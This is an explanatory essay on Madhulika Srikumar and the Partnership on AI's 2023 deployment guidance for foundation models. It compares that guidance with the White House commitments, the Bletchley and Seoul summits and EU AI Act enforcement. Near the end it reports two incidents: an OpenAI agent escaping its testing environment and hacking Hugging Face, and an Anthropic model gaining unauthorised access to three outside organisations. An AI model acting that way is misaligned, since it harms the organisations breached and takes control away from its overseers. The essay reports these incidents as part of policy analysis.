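# Madhulika Srikumar on industry self-governance, voluntary commitments and regulation of AI

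## Who is Madhulika Srikumar, and from what position does she speak?

Madhulika Srikumar, a lawyer by training, heads AI safety work at the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups. There she led the work on *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a voluntary 2023 framework for companies that train foundation models (models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many uses). Much of her work concerns the rules that AI researchers and companies set for themselves, and how those rules fit with law.

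Partnership on AI's (PAI) *Our Team* page lists her as Head of AI Safety. In 2021 she was a program lead in what PAI then called its Safety-Critical AI initiative. She is also a research affiliate and Advisory Board member of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. According to CSER's profile, *Madhulika Srikumar*, her research there examines proposals to regulate compute, the processing power needed to train large models, and whether safety and equity conflict in decisions about the majority world's access to it. Earlier she held fellowships at two policy institutes, New America in Washington and the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, and she has a master's degree in law from Harvard. According to her Tech Policy Press profile, *Madhulika Srikumar*, she aims to "shape industry practices and inform regulation", so she does not present the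 two as competing.

Self-governance means rules that companies or a professional community set for themselves, without legal force. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. In a multistakeholder process, companies, civil society groups, academics and sometimes governments draft rules together. The resulting rules are usually still voluntary, because the participants have no power to legislate. Regulation means binding rules that a public authority can enforce.

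Suppose a café owner puts a sign in the window promising to scrub the kitchen every night. If she stops, she may lose the customers who find out, but probably nothing worse will happen to her. A hygiene law requires her to keep the kitchen clean whether or not she promised to. It also allows an inspector to enter and check, and the authority to fine her or close the café. The inspector's right of entry matters at least as much as the fine, because customers can't see into the kitchen.

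### The Partnership on AI

PAI began with the companies, which funded it with multi-year grants. Partnership on AI's older *Frequently Asked Questions* page dates the founding to late 2016 and credits AI researchers from Apple, Amazon, DeepMind and Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft; six directors from non-profits joined the board in 2017. Its *Transparency and Governance* page gives a slightly different account, in which companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions set it up together. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that academics and non-profit representatives would fill the rest of the board, so the founders planned a mixed body from the start.

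Partnership on AI has since grown to 128 partners in 16 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. The partner list in its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), UNICEF, the BBC, the Korea AI Safety Institute and the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry.

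Companies supplied 53% of PAI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy 47%. Every for-profit partner makes an annual contribution. PAI treats its primary corporate funding as general operating support, so a company cannot direct that money to particular projects or withhold it from others. Some philanthropic money is earmarked for specific work. In May 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled fund, for work on transparency and accountability.

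The bylaws require as many directors from non-profits as from companies. The board listed on the staff page fits that rule, with nine directors from companies (Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, DeepMind, Intel and Capital One) and nine from elsewhere, including the ACLU, the Ford Foundation, the BBC and several universities. Apple's director chairs the board. According to the Partnership on AI, directors approve the overall research strategy but do not decide the substance of individual projects, even when a recommendation would hurt the founding companies' profits.

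Partnership on AI (PAI) says on its *About Us* page, "We are not a trade group or advocacy organization." It claims that it neither speaks for its members' commercial interests nor campaigns for a cause, because partners contribute to its conclusions but "never individually dictate" them. Fortune reported in 2016 that the founders had similarly announced that the group did not intend to lobby governments.

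Today, that does not mean staying out of policy. Partnership on AI says on its *Public Policy* page that it helps "shape AI policy" with bodies such as the OECD, the UN and the US standards agency NIST. Its policy steering committee includes staff from Apple, Microsoft and IBM alongside the heads of civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society. The distinction PAI draws is about whose interests it serves and how it serves them. It is fair to ask whether a body with this membership can maintain that distinction.

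PAI's 2023 guidance is addressed to model providers, the organisations that train foundation models others may build on. In *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*, the MacArthur Foundation, itself a PAI partner, names Anthropic, Google and IBM among the collaborators on the guidance, along with two British research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Google and IBM were also founding funders of PAI with seats on its board, while Anthropic does not appear on the 2025 partner list. So some of the companies the guidance is meant to steer helped to write it, and some help to keep PAI running.

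There is a decent case for this arrangement, because the companies know how they build and release models, and a voluntary rule does nothing unless they adopt it. PAI's safeguards also deal fairly well with the risk of a director suppressing an unwelcome finding. They do less about a subtler problem. People drafting guidance need the companies' knowledge, agreement and yearly contributions, so they have a reason not to propose anything the companies would reject. This is an inference from how PAI is organised, not evidence that anyone softened a particular text. PAI seems to recognise that its independence needs support, since it launched an outside expert council for that purpose in October 2025.

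### Her words and PAI's

Srikumar has said little in public under her name alone, and most of her work appears in documents with many contributors. An interview answer or an article of her own is evidence of what she thinks. A text that she led or co-wrote shows what she was willing to put her name to, though it may differ from what she would have written by herself. A statement by PAI, or by a colleague such as its chief executive Rebecca Finlay, expresses the views of PAI or Finlay. Srikumar may well agree with it, but working at PAI doesn't prove that she does.

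This distinction already matters for the document where her public work on self-governance starts, Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). The white paper made six recommendations on how to publish AI research responsibly. According to its acknowledgments, Rosie Campbell "led the project and writing", while Srikumar "provided feedback". Srikumar discussed the paper on a podcast, so it could easily be mistaken for hers, but its arguments are PAI's, and she developed her own in that context.

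### GPT-2 and the rules researchers set for themselves

The white paper's leading example of such a rule came from OpenAI. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a model that generated text, and released smaller versions first while holding back the largest. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman and 14 co-authors explained that in a "staged release" the developer leaves time between model sizes to analyse risks and benefits before releasing a larger one. OpenAI was worried about misuse, because a model flexible enough to help with prose or programming can also help with harmful writing.

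No law required OpenAI to do this or others to copy it, but some did. Lawfare reported that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large version of their GROVER model, partly because of OpenAI's argument. The start-up AI21 Labs released a model with 345 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), saying that others of that size were already public. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, replicated the full GPT-2, with its 1.5 billion parameters, and planned to publish it, but decided not to, to help establish a norm of responsible release.

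Leahy's case is the best evidence that a norm was forming, since he had the model and gave up the credit for releasing it. It also shows how weak the norm was, because if he had released it, the delay OpenAI was trying to create would have ended that day and nobody could have penalised him.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) wanted a more reliable safeguard than the conscience of whoever held the model. It asked individual researchers to report their motivation, the likely consequences of their work and the computing power they had used, and to make discussing consequences a normal part of research. It asked research leaders to review consequences while a project could still change course, and to commend people who raised problems. It asked conferences and journals to have ordinary reviewers judge how seriously an author had considered harm, and to have a separate, multidisciplinary panel judge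 the harm itself. The panel would also look for ways to publish a risky paper in some form, such as redacting parts of it or releasing it in stages.

The reason for the split is that authors will stop admitting to risks if editors reject papers because of them. PAI saw the same problem on a larger scale among companies, which "might try to distract from risks that relate to their core business practices" by discussing milder ones. It also warned of a "false sense of security", where people who have gone through a review believe they have caught everything. These objections apply to self-governance in general, and PAI deserves credit for raising them against its own proposals. In an appendix, PAI says that effective mitigation needs action from regulators as well as researchers.

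Srikumar talked about this work in August 2021 with Ben Byford, who hosts the Machine Ethics Podcast. The notes to Byford and Srikumar (2021), *60. Responsible AI Research with Madhulika Srikumar*, list GPT-2, scientific openness and "proportional ethical reflection" among the subjects, but don't give her positions on them. Two of these topics match arguments in the white paper. On openness, PAI held that the responsible course for most research is to publish it as widely as possible, and that staged release should be rare. Proportional reflection was its rule of thumb that the bigger a paper's contribution, the more its authors should think about consequences. The author of a small improvement could cite someone else's discussion of the risks. PAI conceded that the rule might tempt authors to play down their contributions.

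A better source for her own view is *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (2022), a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on which she is first author. Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues agreed with an earlier article that the field should debate the merits of impact statements and "other self-governance mechanisms". The field could by then learn from a trial at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which in 2020 had required every paper to carry a statement of its broader impact, good and bad.

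The comment reports poor results. Most researchers in one survey had spent less than two hours on the statement, perhaps at the end of the project, too late to change anything. Other studies found that effort varied widely, that authors preferred to discuss benefits, and that some discussed the impact on their research field but not on society. Many had not wanted to write a statement at all. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who co-chaired the conference's ethics review the following year, described an "over-the-wall" attitude among researchers, who pass their findings to engineers and treat what happens next as the engineers' responsibility. She was speaking at a workshop that Partnership on AI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CIFAR recorded in *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022).

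Srikumar and colleagues took this as a reason to keep ethics review, study it and vary it. They wanted organisers to survey authors and reviewers and publish the findings. They also wanted more kinds of conference to try ethics review, especially those closer to uses such as policing and hiring, and regular meetings where editors, funders, social scientists and policymakers could share what they had learned. They suggested that a conference new to ethics review might start by making it voluntary for authors, who could get used to it without a motive to game it.

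That last suggestion is open to doubt. The NeurIPS statement was compulsory, so its failings are weak evidence of how an optional one would do, and researchers who opt in are likely to be those who already care. In the comment, Srikumar and her co-authors call for more evidence and note that all the studies they cite on the point looked at one conference in one year. Still, the comment is a fair guide to her starting point. They treated voluntary review as a way to begin and to find out what works, and they thought that ethical codes achieve little without shared norms behind them. They asked for no legislation, but the problems they listed included concern about how little corporate laboratories reveal of their internal reviews. Two of the co-authors worked at such laboratories. Joelle Pineau, whom PAI's board list names as a vice-chair, was at Meta, and Campbell had moved to OpenAI.

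Research papers were becoming the smaller part of the problem. The white paper had already acknowledged that in AI the line between publishing research and deploying a product is often unclear. PAI observed that the AI industry had nothing like aviation's established safety standards and accountability mechanisms, and it encouraged companies to work with outsiders to test common protocols for deployment. In 2023, Srikumar led PAI's attempt to write such protocols.

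## What does the 2023 guidance ask of companies, and what can it do without legal force?

Under PAI's guidance, a company that trains a foundation model should test it before release, publish information about it and watch for problems afterwards. The company should do more for more capable models. Because the guidance is voluntary, it can work only if companies choose to follow it, or if customers, journalists and regulators use it to judge them. Whether they do depends a good deal on who wrote the guidance and how exact it is.

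### Who wrote it

PAI first formed a steering committee, in December 2022. According to PAI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*, its members came from the ACLU, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network, and research centres in Canada, the US and the UK. Drafting started in earnest at a workshop IBM hosted on 11 and 12 April 2023. PAI announced the workshop in *Responsible Generative AI* as a meeting of AI laboratories, civil society experts and academics on "Protocols for Responsible Innovation of Large-scale Models".

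Partnership on AI (PAI) set up a dedicated working group in July, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2024). Srikumar and a PAI colleague served on it with 13 people from other organizations. Eight of them worked for companies: Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other five came from research or policy bodies: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and The Future Society. PAI says more than 40 institutions took part in the whole process.

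PAI released the guidance in London on 24 October 2023, shortly before the UK's AI safety summit, and took public comments until 15 January 2024. On its website, PAI credits "a collaborative effort led by Madhulika Srikumar", but says the guidance should not be read as the view of any individual contributor or organisation. This includes Srikumar, who is listed as a contributor.

### From a model to a list of guidelines

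Providers use the guidance through a Partnership on AI (PAI) website that works like a questionnaire. They first pick one of three tiers of capability. A specialised model does a narrow task and carries little risk of misuse elsewhere; PAI's example is a music generator. The advanced tier covers chatbots, image generators and narrow models that could do serious damage, such as one that imitates voices. The frontier tier is for general-purpose models that go well beyond the current state of the art. PAI lists four signs of a frontier model, though a model need not show all of them: much better capabilities, far more computing power than usual, evidence of self-learning, and the ability to act directly in the world. A provider whose model does not fit neatly into one tier should choose the higher one.

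Next the provider picks one of four release types. Open access means publishing at least the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that others can run and alter the model. Restricted access keeps the model on servers where the provider can limit and monitor its use. Closed development keeps it inside the company, apart from a few outside testers. A research release shares a demonstration or experimental model that would need much more work before anyone could sell it. For a major update, such as adding video to a text model, PAI encourages the provider to go through the guidelines again.

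The website then displays the guidelines that apply, out of a possible 22. Partnership on AI groups them under research and development (five), pre-deployment (six), post-deployment (four) and societal impact (seven). Within a guideline there may be baseline practices, which are the suggested minimum, and recommended practices, which go further. Counting the headings on the website gives these totals:

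| | Open access | Restricted access | Closed development | Research release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 10 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Advanced | 19 | 19 | 5 | 10 |
| Frontier | No list | 22 | 8 | 13 |

Only a frontier model under restricted access is subject to all 22 guidelines. Three of them do not apply to advanced or specialised models. Under these three, the provider should develop the model in small steps and test at each one, write a "pre-systems card" setting out its testing plans before research begins, and disclose any severe risks to the labour market.

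Partnership on AI offers no list for frontier models released with open access. It recommends starting with a staged or restricted release instead, and says open access may become viable once providers have demonstrated adequate safeguards.

The short lists for closed development are more worrying. Partnership on AI (PAI) has no guideline on external evaluation or public reporting for a company that keeps a frontier model to itself, although it recommends that outside experts take part in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). PAI seems to have thought of closed development as a stage before release, after which the provider would choose again. But in November 2024, PAI said in *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* that companies might increasingly build models straight into their products without releasing them, and it published a separate checklist for that case.

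### Two providers compared

Suppose a small company publishes a music generator for anyone to download, while a large one sells access to a frontier model on its own servers. Under the 2023 guidance, the music company should test the model itself for unfairness and harmful output, and ideally consult experts and affected users, but it has no guideline on external evaluation. The frontier company should, as a baseline, give outside researchers enough access, computing power and time to evaluate the model properly before deployment. It should also consult independent auditors and commission red-teaming from outsiders chosen to encourage "objective discovery of flaws".

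The gap is smaller on public reporting, and in one respect the frontier company gets more leeway. Both companies should publish their test methods and results, along with a "key ingredient list", which can include the model's computing power, size, architecture and approach to training data. The frontier company should also report environmental and labour effects, but Partnership on AI (PAI) lets it leave out ingredients where sharing them "carries sufficient risk of harm". The music company gets no such exception. The exception is sensible because the details of a very capable model could help someone copy or misuse it. However, PAI does not say who decides whether the risk is sufficient, so in practice the frontier company decides for itself.

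The recommendations differ most on monitoring. For the music generator, PAI recommends only "lightweight" attention to user feedback, for example in forums where people discuss downloaded models. The company can't see how people use their own copies and can't recall them. The frontier company can do both, so its baseline includes continuous monitoring for misuse and for risks that arise when someone combines the model with others. PAI also asks it to have a procedure for restricting or retiring the model, and to report critical incidents to the appropriate regulators and partners.

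### The case for guidance like this

In the launch announcement from Partnership on AI (2023), Srikumar argued that the framework "bridges different outlooks on risks among the AI scientific and ethics communities". Some people worry most about harms that are already happening, such as discrimination or the treatment of workers who label training data. Others worry more about what future models might do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The guidelines cover both concerns. Providers should pay data workers above the local living wage and look for "dangerous capabilities" such as persuasion.

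That is an achievement for a text that Anthropic, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Meta all helped to draft. The length of the list probably made it easier, because nobody has to give up a concern when there is room for 22 guidelines. The harder disagreements are about what to do when two aims conflict. For example, publishing a model's weights lets independent researchers study its biases, but also lets anyone remove its safeguards. PAI took a position on that conflict for frontier models, which counts in favour of Srikumar's claim.

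She also said that providers had to balance safety against the need for a variety of open and restricted models to support user choice, innovation and science. She called for "adaptable, consensus-based frameworks" because companies were deploying models in more and more ways, and nobody yet knew how they would make money from them or what the effects would be. She doesn't mention regulation, and unsurprisingly for a press statement about a product she had just finished, she doesn't mention any weaknesses.

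Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, a member of the steering committee, also argued for the guidance in the same Partnership on AI announcement, pointing out that it covers models "not yet tied to any particular use cases that clearly trigger regulation". A company that uses AI to screen job applicants has to obey discrimination law, but the company that trained the underlying model may not know it will be used for hiring, and a hiring law may not apply to that company. Bhandari still saw a need for law, and began her statement by calling for updated regulation of the harms that automated systems already cause. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who was in the working group, argued that good practice had to keep up with the technology, and that the guidance could set a "normative baseline", a shared idea of the least a responsible provider does.

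PAI argued that broad principles are of little use until someone translates them into practice. The ingredient list does this for transparency. An engineer learns almost nothing from the instruction to "be transparent", but a company can meet or fail to meet a request for the architecture, the training method and the test results.

In April 2023, Partnership on AI's *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety* also said that voluntary norms were important to consider because no one yet knew the full effects of large models. That uncertainty is a good reason to want rules that are easy to change, but a weaker reason to want voluntary ones, since a legislature can impose a general duty and leave the details to a code that a regulator updates. The better argument for a voluntary text in 2023 was that PAI could publish one within the year. PAI's website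 says that the guidance "is not intended to replace regulation".

PAI revised the guidance as it had promised. Public comments persuaded it that it had given too much responsibility to model providers alone. In July 2024, somewhat later than planned, it published new advice that divided the duties for open models among the companies that adapt, host and build on them.

The revision also stated more plainly what does not work. The website's baseline for advanced open models includes safety features that users cannot easily remove and a licence that bans harmful uses. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) acknowledged that people can alter a published model to bypass its safeguards, and that usually only the rights holder can enforce a licence. It added that no robust method existed for marking text as AI-generated, for either open or closed models. A provider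 reading the first version could easily have overestimated how dependable these protections were.

### How much did the companies have to concede?

Drafting by consensus adds to the pressure on PAI to ask only for what the companies would accept. Most of the working group's members from outside PAI worked for companies, though there is no public record of which proposals were dropped.

Living wages for data workers and adequate time for outside evaluators cost money, and not every company would have offered them unprompted. But the strictest requirements applied to frontier models, a tier in which Partnership on AI named no products. It put GPT-4, Claude, ChatGPT, Bard and Llama in the advanced tier, and its only example of a frontier model was "extremely large multimodal models". Meta could therefore accept the advice against releasing frontier models openly without changing how it released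 Llama. Agreeing on rules before anyone has a product to protect may be wise, but such an agreement is weaker evidence of what companies will do once they have one.

Those boundaries have also become outdated. One sign of a frontier model is that it can act directly in the world, and by November 2024 Partnership on AI was describing how companies were building models into assistants and "agents". Read literally, that criterion would move many ordinary commercial products into the top tier. A provider that preferred a shorter list could read the criteria differently, and nobody would correct it because it fills in the questionnaire itself.

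For models released with restricted access, giving outsiders enough information to audit the model and its data is a baseline practice in the specialised and frontier tiers. Partnership on AI only recommends it in the advanced tier, which looks odd because that tier included all the well-known chatbots. This might be a concession to the companies that sold them. It might equally be a mistake, because the website has at least one other, printing the practices for pre-systems cards under the heading on security for closed frontier models. The difference shouldn't be exaggerated, since advanced models do have baseline guidelines on external evaluation and red-teaming.

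The lack of precision is a bigger problem, because two companies could run very different evaluations and both truthfully say they had followed the guidance. PAI says the guidance is "not intended as a comprehensive set of instructions for implementation". It recommends "sufficient" access for outside evaluators but sets no minimum period and no test of independence. It says providers should report critical incidents "according to established criteria", but notes underneath that baseline practices for incident reporting are still emerging. PAI also calls robust third-party auditing an open challenge.

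It isn't clear that any company had promised to follow the guidance, either. Partnership on AI (PAI) reported that 18 organisations had signed on to use its separate framework for AI-generated media, whereas for the deployment guidance it reported more than ten endorsements. The ten statements of support on the website all come from people who had served on PAI's board or steering committee or in the working group. So the guidance was closer to a proposal for what companies might commit to than to a voluntary commitment.

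Staff at a company can still cite such a checklist when they ask for more time to test a model, and outsiders can compare it with what the company did. PAI planned to publish yearly case examples. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists the guidance among the foundations of a later study of 13 providers. Policymakers can also use it. Finlay told the MacArthur Foundation that it was "a guide for practitioners" which also "provides input for policymakers", and several governments were seeking such input in October 2023.

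## How did the guidance relate to the White House commitments, the UK summit and the EU AI Act?

In July 2023, three months before releasing the guidance, Partnership on AI (PAI) described the coming protocols as a living document "to complement, not replace regulatory approaches", and it repeated the point on the guidance website. This is PAI's position, but Srikumar led the work, so she was at least willing to publish on those terms.

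Partnership on AI (PAI) left some requirements to the law. For frontier models, it recommends that providers submit their testing plans to regulators "where required" and share records of each round of development with government bodies "as required". These recommendations have no effect in a country that requires neither. PAI also gave the lack of regulation as one of its reasons for addressing model providers. The guidance could therefore serve as a stopgap where there was no law and as a source of detail for future laws. PAI did not say which duties it wanted legislators to impose, which probably made it easier for companies and civil society groups to agree on the position.

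### The White House commitments

The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight promises. The table pairs each promise with the closest of PAI's 22 guidelines, using PAI's numbering and its checklist for frontier models with restricted access. The pairings are an interpretation of the two texts, not PAI's.

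| White House commitment | Closest PAI guidelines | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models internally and externally | 1, 6, 7, 8 (risk scanning, internal and external evaluation, red-teaming) | The White House lists dangers to test for, such as weapons development and self-replication. PAI says more about the access that outside testers need. |
| 2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 13 (incident reporting) | Companies promised the White House to establish or join a forum. PAI wants them to notify regulators of critical incidents. |
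| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | 3 (security) | The White House adds measures against insider threats. |
| 4. Reward outsiders who find flaws | 3, 13 (security, incident reporting) | PAI recommends bounties but does not make them a baseline practice. |
| 5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 21 (synthetic content) | PAI also recommends research on identifying AI-generated text. |
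| 6. Report capabilities, limits and appropriate uses | 9, 10 (public reporting, documentation for developers) | PAI adds technical "ingredients" such as architecture and computing power. |
| 7. Prioritise research on bias, discrimination and privacy | 6, 18 (internal evaluation, human rights) | The White House promise is mostly about research. PAI wants each company to test its own model. |
| 8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | None | PAI has no guideline on what models should be for. |

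Seven of the eight White House commitments have at least a partial counterpart in the guidance. The exception is a pledge to work on problems such as climate change and cancer, which is more a statement of purpose than a safeguard. The White House text is more exact than the guidance on security. Companies promised to restrict access to model weights to staff who need it for their jobs, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats.

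PAI's guidance covers models from planning to retirement, whereas the White House commitments mostly concern the release of new models. It also covers people whom the White House text barely mentions. Under the guidance, workers who label training data should get instructions that have been tested for clarity, a way to report problems and the right to decline tasks. Before deployment, the provider should assess the model's effects on human rights, using the UN's principles for business and the White House's own Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It should measure and report energy use and carbon emissions. It should also consult experts and affected communities, then decide how severe a risk to jobs must be to require disclosure. The civil society groups that took part in the drafting may well be the reason for these additions, though no public record shows who proposed them.

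The texts also differ in scope. Where a White House commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those more powerful overall than the company's own most advanced model at the time. A company could therefore release weaker models without those commitments applying, whereas PAI has guidelines even for a music generator. However, companies had made the White House commitments, while PAI could not show that any had promised to follow its guidance.

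Companies intended the White House commitments to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into ...". That wording leaves open who decides whether a new rule covers the same issues, and whether a European law would end the commitments. PAI set no such end point for its guidance because it expected to keep revising it alongside any law.

In its July response, Partnership on AI welcomed the commitments but said that "more voices are needed" to turn them into guardrails with "impact and accountability". PAI had an interest in saying so, because the same statement promoted its own drafting process as the way to include those voices. Still, it had a point about accountability, since the White House text has no procedure for checking whether a company has kept its word, though PAI's guidance did not have one either.

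The similarities don't show that either text shaped the other. PAI began drafting in April 2023, before the first White House announcement, and by October it was describing its guidance as a complement to "single stakeholder approaches". The White House text names the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, as an example of a shared standard, but does not mention PAI. Red-teaming and public reporting were common ideas in the field by 2023, so both groups could have picked them up independently.

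### From Bletchley to Seoul

Partnership on AI (PAI) released the guidance at its policy forum in London, eight days before the UK government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. PAI said it wanted to help inform AI governance ahead of the summit. Francesca Rossi, IBM's head of AI ethics and a PAI board member, urged policymakers attending the summit to learn from PAI's process and "bring additional voices to the table". PAI's announcement did not propose specific text for governments to adopt.

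Finlay chaired a roundtable at Bletchley on what national policymakers should do about AI's risks and opportunities. In her account, Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*, she praised the civil society delegates and was impressed by the number of governments that don't usually take part in such talks. But she wrote that gatherings like this remind her "of who is not in the room", without naming the missing groups. She was glad that 25 organisations came together for the AI Fringe, a programme of events outside the summit, and hoped it would become a tradition.

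Finlay was more specific about oversight than PAI had been in July. She counted laws among the tools governments could use, and said that participants in her roundtable had rejected the idea of a choice between regulation and innovation. She also called a $200 million pledge by ten foundations crucial, because it would help civil society groups ensure that companies met their obligations on safe releases and "external oversight". The pledge is a practical way to fund outside checks without relying on money from the companies being checked, though the groups still depend on what those companies let them see.

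At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They also announced a report on the state of the science, and the UK and US announced national AI safety institutes. Finlay does not suggest that PAI's guidance affected these decisions, and she mentions it only as a draft open for comment. A draft published eight days earlier could hardly have changed much in a declaration that so many governments had to approve.

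The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to the guidance because companies made promises about how they would manage risk. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the Middle East. Each agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures severe risks and the threshold above which it would consider them intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

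PAI's guidance has a weaker version of this idea. As a baseline, PAI recommends that providers set up risk management structures that define, among other things, when not to release a model. It also recommends a written "safety case" for why a frontier model is safe enough to develop. The Seoul companies went further by promising in advance to stop at a threshold. But they would set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", so a company could choose a very permissive threshold and still keep the promise.

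Several people who welcomed the Seoul commitments did not think they were enough. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to signatory xAI, thought the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, which had helped draft PAI's guidance, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

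Every company in PAI's 2023 working group except Apple signed the Seoul commitments. The UK government said those commitments built on the agreements at Bletchley, the White House commitments and a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies, but it did not name PAI.

### PAI's advice on the EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act, a binding law from 2024, has separate rules for foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models. As EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) explains, all providers must document their models for the authorities or for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risks", must also address dangers of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents, and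 loss of human control.

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice. The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a provider can sign the Code or comply with its chapters "another way". Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties are mandatory. This arrangement is close to what PAI meant by complementing regulation, with companies and civil society helping to write the practical detail and a public authority able to enforce the law.

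Independent experts published the first draft of the Code in November 2024. That month Partnership on AI offered the drafters and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, three lessons from its own guidance. It advised them to expect to revise the Code, to adapt it to different models and types of release, and to look beyond model providers to the companies that adapt, host and build on models. It also said that its new checklist for frontier models was "meant to inform" the Code, but this does not show that the drafters used the checklist.

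The final Code came out in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. PAI's advice fits it to differing degrees:

- **Revision:** The Act already provided for the AI Office to encourage reviews of codes of practice. PAI and the legislators agreed on this point, but the legislators had got there first.
- **Tailoring:** The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act also exempts many openly released models from the documentation duties, unless they pose such a risk. That is simpler than PAI's grid of capability tiers and release types. It also uses a measure PAI was wary of, since the Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In its 2023 guidance, Partnership on AI had avoided "solely equating model size or generality with risk".
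- **The value chain:** The Code is for model providers. Companies that build on their models appear mainly as recipients of documentation, although other parts of the Act impose duties on some of them. This is the advice the final Code reflects least.

A numerical threshold is crude, but a provider can work out in advance whether it applies, whereas PAI's "frontier" tier depends on the provider's own judgement. In *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a 2024 PAI report comparing eight policy frameworks, Srikumar's colleagues Howell and Ifayemi urged governments to agree on thresholds for deciding which models need extra safeguards. They also wanted the EU Code to fit with other frameworks, especially the G7's, so that auditors and researchers could compare models across borders, but they warned against settling on the "lowest common denominator" to achieve this.

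Some of what PAI had added to the White House list is also in EU law, in narrower form. The Act requires providers to include a model's known or estimated energy consumption in the technical documentation they keep for the authorities, and its systemic risks include threats to fundamental rights. It places no duty on model providers concerning the pay of data workers. These overlaps do not show that PAI influenced the Act or the Code, because the Act was already law when PAI gave its advice and many other organisations were also advising the drafters.

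### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the enforcement date for general-purpose models stayed the same.

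The AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a provider to reduce risks. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in September that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

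The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said they dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. PAI has a guideline on each of those subjects. A provider that ignores PAI's guidelines may be criticised, but one that ignores the AI Office risks a fine.

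Two incidents quickly tested the new powers. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews report, they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. This clearly illustrates what law adds to voluntary disclosure, since the regulator could ask for what the companies had chosen not to share.

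The Act may still not apply to the conduct in question, because these models caused damage during testing. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers what happens during tests. PAI's guidance has a similar weakness, since its lists for closed development are short.

In late November the Commission was still gathering information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, three civil society groups, including The Future Society, which had a seat in PAI's working group, also wrote an open letter to EU leaders calling for full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that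 the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

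## Where does voluntary guidance fall short, and what would make companies accountable?

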